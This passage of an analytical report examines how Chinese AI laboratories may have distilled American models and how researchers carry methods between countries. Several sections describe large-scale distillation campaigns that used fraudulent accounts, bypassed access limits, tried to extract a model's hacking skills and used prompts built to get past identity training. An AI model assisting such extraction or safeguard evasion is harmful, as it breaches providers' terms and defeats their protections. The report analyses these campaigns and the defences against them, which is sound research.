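If distillation is worth that much, Chinese companies would fall far behind without it. Anthropic, which has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, says competitors can acquire powerful abilities this way "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of developing them independently. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), which proposes a way to protect closed models, likewise assumes that anyone with paid access can cheaply reproduce a substantial fraction of a frontier model's ability.

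Others think that distillation mostly gives reasoning training a quick start. In reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts, because another model's answers do not show the model its own mistakes. Lambert notes in the Interconnects essay that generating those attempts uses most of the compute in this stage, and a rival's outputs cannot replace them. Distilled examples help earlier, by making the model good enough that some of its attempts succeed and earn a reward. A laboratory without a teacher model could instead keep its own model's few correct answers, train on those and repeat, though this would take extra compute. It could also pay experts to write worked solutions, as American laboratories do through companies such as Scale and Mercor. China has plenty of mathematicians and engineers who could do this work.

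R1-Zero is the best evidence for this view, but it isn't a clean test because its base model was trained on web pages that contained a lot of worked reasoning as well as answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's experiment on a small Qwen model older than o1 is cleaner, but it doesn't show how well a large model would do.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Lambert calls training on model-written data arguably the most useful everyday method for improving a model, and thinks that distilling from the leader in a field can produce massive gains for a laboratory with no training set-up in that field. But he denies that distillation is crucial to the Chinese laboratories, or that anyone could easily measure its effect in months. He also stresses that it is hard to use, because outputs from a particular teacher model sometimes make a student model worse, for reasons that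 take research to find.

The volume of data that could have been collected supports taking distillation seriously. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, compared with 20 billion in the equivalent part of Olmo 3's training data and 4.3 billion in the R1 experiment. He thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model.

The two sides disagree about how well a laboratory could replace American teacher models if it lost access to them. Distillation saves a laboratory compute, because the American company's chips generate the training examples. A Chinese laboratory that switched to its own model or a domestic rival's would need its own chips for this, and it is short of them. However, the teacher experiments suggest that a weaker domestic model often works nearly as well. The loss from switching would therefore probably be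 smaller than the six to eight months calculated above, and largest in new fields such as long coding tasks, where there are few good teachers. No published experiment has measured what happens when a frontier laboratory is cut off from its rivals' outputs.

### Detecting a teacher from the student's answers

Outsiders could settle part of the argument if a model's answers revealed which other model's outputs it had been trained on. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried two tests for this in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*.

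In one experiment, researchers asked models questions such as which company had developed them, using prompts designed to get past what the developer had taught the model about its identity. A second model checked the replies against the facts. DeepSeek-V3 claimed to be another company's model in 25% of attempts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost no suspicious replies. Of the false identities that Alibaba's Qwen-Max gave, 32% involved Claude.

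In the second test, a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4o and scores their similarity in style, logic and content, up to a total of 5. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10 and Qwen-Max 4.17, close to the 4.24 scored by an older version of GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 scored 3.63 and Claude 3.74.

Both tests have serious weaknesses. Some of the prompts invite the model to play a role, and when the team excluded cases in which the prompt might have suggested the answer, DeepSeek-V3's result fell from 25% to 7%. A model can also pick up the phrase "I am ChatGPT" from ordinary web pages. Fine-tuning can remove the evidence, so a careful distiller could easily pass. The untuned 72-billion Qwen2.5 gave a false identity in 21% of attempts, and the finished version gave one in none. Microsoft's Phi-4, which was openly trained on GPT outputs, did not get the highest score on the identity test because it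 mostly named Microsoft as its maker.

The team's own results also give reason to doubt the resemblance scores. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, which is known to have learned from R1, scored 3.77 for resemblance to R1. R1 scored 4.68 for resemblance to o1-preview, higher than OpenAI's finished o1, which scored 4.50. Either the test puts a known student far below a suspected one, or it mostly measures how large, capable models tend to answer. The team showed that scores rise when a model trains on the reference answers, but it trained the model on the same questions it used for the test.

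Other researchers compare which words models overuse and use the results to draw family trees of the models. Epoch AI's essay mentions one such tree, in which DeepSeek seems to have switched from OpenAI's outputs to Google's, though the author is unsure how much weight the tree deserves. He has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's data. Such evidence can raise suspicion, but it can't show when the copying happened or how much a company gained from it.

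### How fast a student can follow

Distillation can begin on the day a model is released and produce results in less than three months. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) describes work by a team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which started when OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. By 22 November, two days after DeepSeek put its preview of R1 online, the team had fine-tuned an existing model on tens of thousands of distilled examples, and that model had beaten o1-preview on AIME. DeepSeek had built a reinforcement learning method for reasoning, while the university team got a competitive score on this one contest without building such a method.

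Larger sets of examples can also be produced quickly. DeepSeek used about 5,000 GPU-hours to create the data for the R1 experiment, or roughly ten hours on the 512 chips it used to train R1. The whole R1 project took 147,000 GPU-hours. A company that distils a closed model may need weeks, because it has to send its questions through accounts that the owner can limit or close. That is still much quicker than the two to four months that the fastest Chinese companies took to reproduce the method itself.

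*Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out that the teacher in the Shanghai result was o1-mini, which also beats o1-preview on AIME. The student's win over o1-preview therefore doesn't show that it surpassed its teacher. Perfect imitation would only reproduce the teacher, because the training loss is zero once the student matches it.

A student model can slightly outperform its teacher when the developer adds information the teacher lacked. DeepSeek trained a full-sized model on the same filtered answers, and it scored 78.1% on AIME, against 74.0% for the intermediate R1 that had written them, a difference of about one problem in 30. The two models were almost level on MATH and GPQA. The improvement probably came from the answer key DeepSeek used to remove mistakes, which the teacher did not have. Lambert gives a commercial example in which Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was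 at one point ahead of its larger Opus. He attributes this partly to how well Anthropic had distilled Opus, along with fast development and good data.

Distillation shortens the capability lag but not the concealment period, because outsiders cannot collect answers from a model that its developer has not released. Leading laboratories keep some models internal and use them to produce training data for the next generation. By the time a follower can query a new American model, its developer may already be training on the outputs of a better one.

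## Reported distillation campaigns against American models

Throughout 2026, American AI companies and the US government accused Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models. Almost all the figures come from the accusers. A company can count the requests to its servers and try to trace who sent them, but it cannot see what the sender does with the answers. Outsiders can test the finished Chinese model but cannot inspect its training data. The allegations are therefore better evidence of how quickly followers start collecting outputs than of how much they gain from them.

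### The February disclosures

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, after the success of R1, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security, an online journal on security law. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* adds that OpenAI thought the aim was to recreate the whole process of training a model. Google's security staff reported similar attempts on Gemini.

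Anthropic published the first detailed count the same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company does not sell Claude in China, but it found over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 accounts that it calls fraudulent. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

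MiniMax and Moonshot mostly targeted coding and the use of software tools. To produce training examples, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer. It also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. In this second method, the student model learns from its own attempts, and the American model only grades them.

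Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, which rest on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies that saw the same activity. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched other accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check these attributions because Anthropic did not publish its logs. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it supports export controls on chips and argued in the same post that China's rapid progress does not show that those controls have failed.

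Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This is the shortest delay on record for any channel, but it covers only the start of data collection. Anthropic did not publish the time from the first request to the launch of the MiniMax model that used the data.

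### The September counts

In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much larger figures. Because the figures cover different periods, the table also gives a daily average, which assumes that a count for May to July covers all 92 days.

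| Company | February count | September count | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
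| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | None | | |

The June and September counts for Alibaba overlap, so they cannot be added together. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of the exchanges came after 5 June, at more than three times the earlier daily rate. Alibaba may have sped up its querying, or Anthropic may have got better at tracing accounts to Alibaba.

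The number of exchanges can also differ from the number of training examples a company obtained. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' questions to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. It found that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which would not appear in a count of its own requests.

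Alibaba also allegedly had Claude help build its training environments and research new model designs, which is not distillation. This kind of help speeds up a laboratory's own research, as hiring more engineers would, but doesn't give it another company's training method.

Anthropic says Alibaba used reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to improve Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But Alibaba had released Qwen3.7-Max by the end of May, so most of the exchanges in the May-to-July count came too late to improve it. Alibaba either used them for later models or had already collected many others before May that are not in the count.

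Zhipu collected reasoning from Opus 4.8 in June, within about five weeks of its release. While preparing its own model, GLM-5.3, it also tried to extract the hacking skills of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu gave up and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model.

### What others have found

*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Chinese researchers and companies describe using American models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems, then training Qwen and other domestic models on the results. This is the best evidence that does not depend on an American company's logs. It shows that the practice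 is common in Chinese industry, but it mostly concerns small models for practical uses, so it provides little evidence about the few laboratories near the frontier.

After Kimi K3's release in July, users shared a screenshot in which the model called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Like Lee and colleagues' identity test, this is weak evidence of distillation, and Anthropic's September allegation adds another reason for doubt. Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights, so the answers presumably came from its online service. If that service sometimes forwarded questions to Claude, Claude may have written some of the answers. Repeating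 the test on the downloaded weights would remove this doubt.

The same allegation matters for benchmarks because testers who reach a Chinese model through its maker's own service could, in principle, be scoring Claude instead. Testers can avoid this risk by running the weights themselves.

### Checking the US government's advisory

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their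 strategy.

The agencies may have evidence that no company has, but their accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models copied and don't explain how the agencies know. The advisory may also rest partly on the companies' reports, so it may not independently confirm them.

The agencies' DeepSeek section lists 12 American models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1, but DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025, before most of the 12 existed. It later released several updates under the same names, so the table matches each source model to the first version released after it.

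| American model | Released | First later DeepSeek version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Original V3 (December 2024) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Original V3 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324 (March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528 (May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | R1-0528, six days later |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, about two weeks later |
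| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not exactly match any OpenAI model's name. The list makes sense only if "V3" includes V3.1 and V3.2, and even then three of the models came out after mid-2025. The agencies also say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, a few weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so the agencies probably mean a later update.

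The errors may be only loose labelling, but they affect what the advisory can prove about the original R1, the model that set off the argument over China's speed. The only listed sources that clearly existed in time are GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and neither is a reasoning model. The list does not include o1, so the advisory does not support the idea that DeepSeek built R1 from o1's reasoning.

The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Collecting that model's outputs requires no access to OpenAI's systems, so its inclusion suggests that the agencies listed every American model Moonshot used, whether or not the use was improper.

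### Five weeks from Fable 5 to Kimi K3

The advisory claims that Moonshot used significant amounts of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, had made the same accusation in July, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June.

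Customers could use Fable for only about half of that time, or about 18 days. Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison (2026) reproduces. Fable also had a filter for distillation requests, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. When the filter caught a request, Opus 4.8 answered instead, so part of any data collected would have come from the weaker model.

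Eighteen days would still have been enough to collect a useful number of answers from Fable. In ten days in June, Zhipu put 770,609 exchanges through its pipeline for Claude's reasoning, about as many as the 804,745 examples DeepSeek used to distil R1 into small models. But 18 days is far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, so Fable's answers could only have contributed to the last stages of training. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May. The claim is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the time such a model takes to train.

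Anthropic, the company best placed to see any copying of Fable, has not publicly confirmed the claim. The only case involving Fable in its September report is Zhipu's abandoned attempt, and the report describes Moonshot as collecting mainly from Opus. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic published only a selection of cases and Moonshot might have reached Fable through a route that Anthropic could not trace to Moonshot.

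If the agencies are right, a Chinese laboratory took about five weeks to turn a new American model's outputs into part of a released product. K3 still trailed Fable on Epoch AI's index, so quick access to the best teacher model did not produce an equally good one.

Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, probably for training. If so, K3's strength may come as much from extra compute as from distilling Claude.

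### Denials and the law

Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3, and told China's *National Business Daily* in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. This does not amount to denying that it ever used Claude's outputs. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw no evidence for the accusation, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

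China's commerce ministry responded to the advisory on 9 September. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that the ministry's spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Chinese officials had been a little more accommodating in private talks in Chengdu in July. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

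The two governments agree that distillation as such is legal. Kratsios calls the legitimate kind vital to open innovation and objects to covert copying on a large scale. Anthropic says the campaigns broke its terms of service and regional limits, which would make them at least a breach of contract. Fraud in opening or paying for accounts would be unlawful whatever the purpose. The dispute is over whether the campaigns were also theft. For that, a court would have to accept that answers sold to customers, or the hidden reasoning behind them, are the developer's protected property. Fortune (2026) draws an awkward comparison with Anthropic's own $1.5 billion settlement, in September 2025, with authors who accused it of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries to train its models.

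Export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*. In April the White House issued a memorandum on such distillation, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill. In July Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that sanctions and trade blacklisting would be "on the table" for distillation that amounts to theft. Sokhansanj, a legal commentator, wants policymakers to ask first how much distillation contributes to the threat.

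### Closing the channel

In April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began to share information about copying attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic has since added identity checks and filters that block suspicious requests, and has begun showing summaries in place of Claude's full reasoning. Another safeguard, "preserved thinking", makes the full reasoning harder to extract. For Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, it covers only API accounts (those that outside software uses) opened since 31 August 2026, but for the newer Fable 5.2 it covers all API accounts. The three agencies recommend going further by subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful.

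On 12 October Anthropic reported that distillers were extracting 90% to 99% fewer tokens of Claude's reasoning than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The company said its filters wrongly blocked fewer than one request in a thousand. It also acknowledged that it had turned away significant revenue, as The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports. Since late September it has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive.

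KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes the main limits of Anthropic's claim that it reduced attacks by 90 to 99%. Anthropic measured the reduction itself, without an independent audit, and only on its own platform, so distillers may have moved to other companies' models. The figure also covers reasoning but not final answers, which are still useful for training.

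Even a 99% cut may leave many exchanges. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million a day, so a cut of 90% to 99%, if it applied evenly, would leave between 30,000 and 300,000 a day. At the lower rate, Alibaba would need about four weeks to collect as many examples as DeepSeek used in the R1 experiment, and at the higher rate less than three days. A company training a much larger model on long coding tasks would want far more examples, so the cut would hurt it more.

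### What happens to the lag now

The countermeasures are a natural test of how much distillation matters. Chinese models trailed American ones by four to six months in 2026 on Epoch's index, and Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag for leading Chinese open models at four to seven months. If those models depend heavily on American outputs, the lag should grow over the next few releases, by up to the six to eight months that Chinese laboratories may gain from distillation. If the laboratories can use their own or each other's models as teachers instead, the lag should stay about the same.

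Better safeguards against distillation may already be having an effect. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but did not, and one unnamed person told Reuters that the safeguards were part of the reason. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4 that month, which it built on an existing, smaller model.

On 19 November a second American measure, a Commerce Department rule, began to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot, which has released a major model every six months, expects to need a year or more between releases if it loses all such access, according to the same Reuters report. A wider lag in 2027 could therefore come from losing access to chips, to American models for distillation, or to both.

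Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests a way to separate the effects of distillation safeguards from those of compute limits in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Safeguards affect the later stages of training, so they should first slow updates to existing models. Compute limits affect the main training run, so they should delay new flagships. Some data-centre operators that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission to continue, so updates released before then would mostly show the effect of the safeguards.

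Companies also differ in how exposed they are to the chip rule. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres than developers such as Zhipu and DeepSeek, which have been working with Huawei on domestic systems. If DeepSeek also fell further behind, lost access to American outputs would be a more likely cause. Zhipu is a less useful comparison because one of Reuters' sources expects the chip rule to delay GLM-5.5 too.

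The effect will take time to show. The lag has shifted by several months before without any such intervention, so one late model would prove little. Chinese laboratories can also keep training on what they collected before October, including most of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. A steady lag in early 2027 would be only weak evidence that distillation never mattered. The evidence would be stronger if the lag stayed steady through models whose makers had to replace Claude's outputs with their own.

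## Researchers who move between countries

A company can close accounts and filter requests to try to stop rivals from training on its model's answers. It can do much less to stop researchers who resign from taking their tacit knowledge to a new employer, sometimes in another country.

### What people know that papers leave out

Laboratories seldom publish their failed experiments. A researcher who worked on DeepSeek's reasoning models could have told a new employer in one sentence that the method had failed on small models, which would have saved the employer from repeating the failed experiments. Researchers can remember such a result without notes, and the old employer cannot tell from a rival's finished model which experiments the rival skipped.

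The skill of running a large training job takes longer to pass on. Someone who has traced a fault like the sudden jumps in V4's error will recognise it sooner the next time. In Cottier's study, the groups that struggled to copy GPT-3 were short of both compute and engineers with this experience.

Researchers also learn which published results to trust. Papers report many more improvements than a laboratory can use, and these have often been tested only on small models. When a company tries some of them at full scale, the employees who run the tests learn which ones still work.

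Employees cannot memorize a large training pipeline, though some have stolen the files. A researcher's knowledge also starts to go out of date on the day they leave.

### Émigré chemists and ethnic networks

The most careful measurements of what migrating scientists bring with them come from fields other than AI. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists from German universities, and many of the chemists moved to the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' research fields compared with the fields of other German chemists.

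That comparison alone could mislead, because the émigrés might have gone into fields that Americans were already taking up. The economists therefore used the dismissed chemists' pre-1933 fields to predict where émigrés would have an effect. The German government did not base the dismissals on which fields had good prospects in America, so American demand is unlikely to explain a rise in those fields. This analysis also found a substantial increase.

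Jewish émigrés who fled the Nazis increased American patenting mainly by attracting new American researchers to their fields, not by making the inventors already there more productive. The evidence is the patent histories of more than 500,000 American inventors, according to *Jews who fled Nazis revolutionized US science, Stanford economist says* (2014). NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014) adds that patenting stayed high into the 1950s. The study is good evidence that people carry knowledge across borders, but it measures the effect over decades, while an AI laboratory that hires a foreign researcher hopes for results within a year.

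Knowledge can also reach a country from emigrants who never return. Kerr (2008), in *Ethnic Scientific Communities and International Technology Diffusion*, used the names on American patents to estimate inventors' ethnic backgrounds, and found from international patent citations that knowledge spreads through ethnic networks. He also estimated that a 10% increase in a country's scientific ties to the American technological frontier raises its manufacturing output by 1% to 3%. Because growing economies might build more such ties, he used changes in American immigration quotas to check that growth was not causing the ties.

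A name is a crude guide to someone's contacts, since an inventor with a Chinese surname may have no ties to China. Manufacturing output is also only distantly related to a method for training language models. Still, Kerr's result means that counting the researchers who return home will miss some of the knowledge that reaches their home countries.

### How many researchers go back to China

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, tracks 100 researchers who took their first degree in China and were at American institutions in 2019. They come from an earlier Paulson Institute study, which picked 175 papers at random from those accepted at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, and recorded where their 675 authors had studied and worked. By 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American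 institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

Ten out of 100 over six years is a slow flow, although the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. This fits an older finding in CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.*, which reports that nine in ten Chinese students who completed AI doctorates in the United States up to 2018 stayed for at least five years. The Carnegie count may miss a few moves because it classifies people by where their employer is headquartered. Someone who moved to an American company's lab in Beijing would still count as having stayed.

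A few returnees can matter a great deal, however. Of the ten, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Moonshot released Kimi K3 three years later.

AlShebli and colleagues found that most AI scientists who moved to China between 2000 and 2021 came from the United States, and most who moved to the United States came from China. They also found that those moving to China had more experience, papers and citations than those moving to the United States. Their count leaves out anyone who moved before publishing a paper, including many students.

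Fewer Chinese researchers may be going abroad. The Paulson Institute repeated its survey with authors from NeurIPS 2022 and noted that more of those from China were choosing to stay there, though it gave no percentage. If that continues, fewer people will have the experience and contacts to carry methods into or out of China.

### The careers of DeepSeek's authors

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Johnston and Zegart traced the careers of the 223 researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers. Their June 2026 update for Stanford's Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could find, 145 (53.5%) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had held an American affiliation at some point.

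The update also reports that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This is not a return rate, and it need not contradict Carnegie's 10%, because the two studies sampled different people. Sheehan and Zhuang started with researchers in the United States and looked at where they went. Johnston and Zegart started with people who had written a Chinese company's papers, most of whom would naturally be living in China. The same problem weakens their finding that longer stays in the United States did not make researchers less likely to return. That finding also rests on only 13 people who had spent five or more years there.

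The data are more useful for testing whether a laboratory needs people with foreign experience. DeepSeek put a preview of R1 online ten weeks after o1-preview came out, and more than half of the authors with known careers had never held a foreign affiliation. But those with foreign affiliations may have supplied what the others lacked. Of the 31 researchers who appear on all seven papers, only ten had purely Chinese careers. The other 21 had either been abroad or left no record of their careers.

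Even the American affiliations are weak evidence of access to commercial secrets. In the 2025 study, 63% of the researchers with American ties had spent only one year in the country, and affiliation records don't distinguish a year as a visiting student from a year at OpenAI.

### From American laboratories to Chinese ones

Commercial methods are most likely to spread between countries through researchers who leave a leading American company for a Chinese one. The dates of a few such moves are public, as is the date of one move in the other direction.

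| Researcher | From | To | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Yonghui | Google DeepMind | ByteDance | Early 2025 |
| Yao Shunyu | OpenAI | Tencent | Left September 2025, joined December 2025 |
| Hao Zhou | Google DeepMind | Alibaba | By June 2026 |
| Tian Yonglong | OpenAI | Tencent | By July 2026 |
| Yao Xingcheng | Tencent | Thinking Machines Lab, US | Left July 2026, joined by mid-September |

Wu was a research vice-president at Google DeepMind before he went to ByteDance to lead research at Seed, its AI division, according to NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push*. ByteDance already had its Doubao models by then, so it is hard to say which later improvements, if any, were due to him.

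Yao Shunyu's move is easier to trace because Tencent rebuilt its Hunyuan language models after he took charge of them. VietTimes' *Rời OpenAI về Trung Quốc ở tuổi 27* reports that he joined OpenAI in August 2024 and led work there on an agent that operates a computer. In April 2026 Tencent released a preview of Hy3, its first model under him, four months after he arrived and seven months after he left OpenAI.

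*姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯* (郑, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes what he changed. He threw out a large amount of training data that he judged useless and concentrated on quality. The team paid less attention to public rankings and began designing the model together with Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot. None of this is secret, and using good data is textbook advice. His contribution seems to have been deciding which data to discard and having enough authority to make a large company do it.

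Tencent released the finished Hy3 by early July, with the same 295 billion parameters as the preview. The company attributes the improvement to more computing power and better data in the later stages of training. Tencent says Hy3 matches much larger flagship models, but a company's own comparisons deserve caution, as DeepSeek's claims for V4 showed.

Hy4 followed in November, 11 months after Yao Shunyu joined. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* reports that his team said the model still had a lot of room for improvement, especially in the later stages of training, and that Tencent was investing heavily in large-scale reinforcement learning. Most teams would say something similar about their latest model, but Tencent had by then had a former OpenAI researcher in charge for almost a year and was still building up the kind of training for which OpenAI's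 reasoning models are best known. A new leader can explain what to do within days, but the company still has to find the chips, write the training problems and run the experiments.

Outsiders cannot tell whether Hy3 contains any method that OpenAI had kept private. Yao Shunyu suggested that it does not when he said at a Tencent event in June that the general methods had matured and the harder task was now to find good problems for them, according to the transcript in Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent's AI Journey*. That may be true, but a former OpenAI employee with a duty of confidentiality could hardly say otherwise in public.

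Judging only by the dates, hiring him was no faster than copying from an announcement. The fastest Chinese companies had reasoning models two to four months after o1-preview, and no one has shown that they recruited its developers. But Tencent was also rebuilding its models at the time, so the comparison is a little unfair.

Tencent's later hiring resembles what happened with the émigré chemists, who drew other people into their fields. Tian Yonglong had worked with Yao Shunyu at OpenAI, and both had studied at Tsinghua University. The Standard's *Former OpenAI technical researcher Tian Yonglong joins Tencent's LLM team* says he worked on OpenAI's main systems for generating images and other media. By September he headed Tencent's work on multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, according to TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal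 head* (2026).

Tencent also lost Yao Xingcheng, who ran the main training stage for its Hunyuan models and left in July for Thinking Machines Lab, the American start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. 杨 (2026), in *消息称前腾讯混元预训练负责人姚星丞，加入OpenAI前CTO所创AI公司*, attributes this to unnamed sources. If they are right, an American company now employs someone who knows how Tencent trains its models and which of its attempts failed.

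### Pay, visas and non-compete clauses

Pay mostly pulls researchers towards the United States. Pay packages in Silicon Valley are often two or three times those at large Chinese technology companies, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*. Yao Xingcheng reportedly earned tens of millions of yuan (several million dollars) a year at Tencent, and Thinking Machines Lab still offered him clearly more. Chinese companies can compete by offering senior positions. Yao Shunyu became Tencent's chief AI scientist at 27, and some Chinese researchers in the United States feel that prejudice limits how far they can rise there.

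American visa policy has had the opposite effect from pay. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays in visa renewals after 2018, which left many Chinese students unsure whether they could finish their degrees and stay to work. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. These policies aimed partly to keep technology from China, but researchers who give up and go home take what they have learned with them.

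Employment law also affects how soon a researcher can use that knowledge elsewhere. A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, does not enforce such clauses, so a researcher can resign from one laboratory and start at a rival the following week. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law still apply.

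Chinese law allows non-compete clauses of up to two years for senior staff and others who hold company secrets, if the employer compensates them during that period. The longest replication period in the earlier timelines was 19 months, so an employer that fully enforced a two-year clause would prevent departing staff from taking most methods to a rival before those methods had spread by other routes. These clauses are harder to enforce once the employee has moved to California.

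### China's limits on travel

The Chinese government has begun to control the movement of AI researchers directly. In 2025 it advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. In May 2026, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that some AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval for any foreign trip, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials decided whom to restrict based on their importance to the country, regardless of rank. China had long applied such limits to nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies, but seldom to people at private firms.

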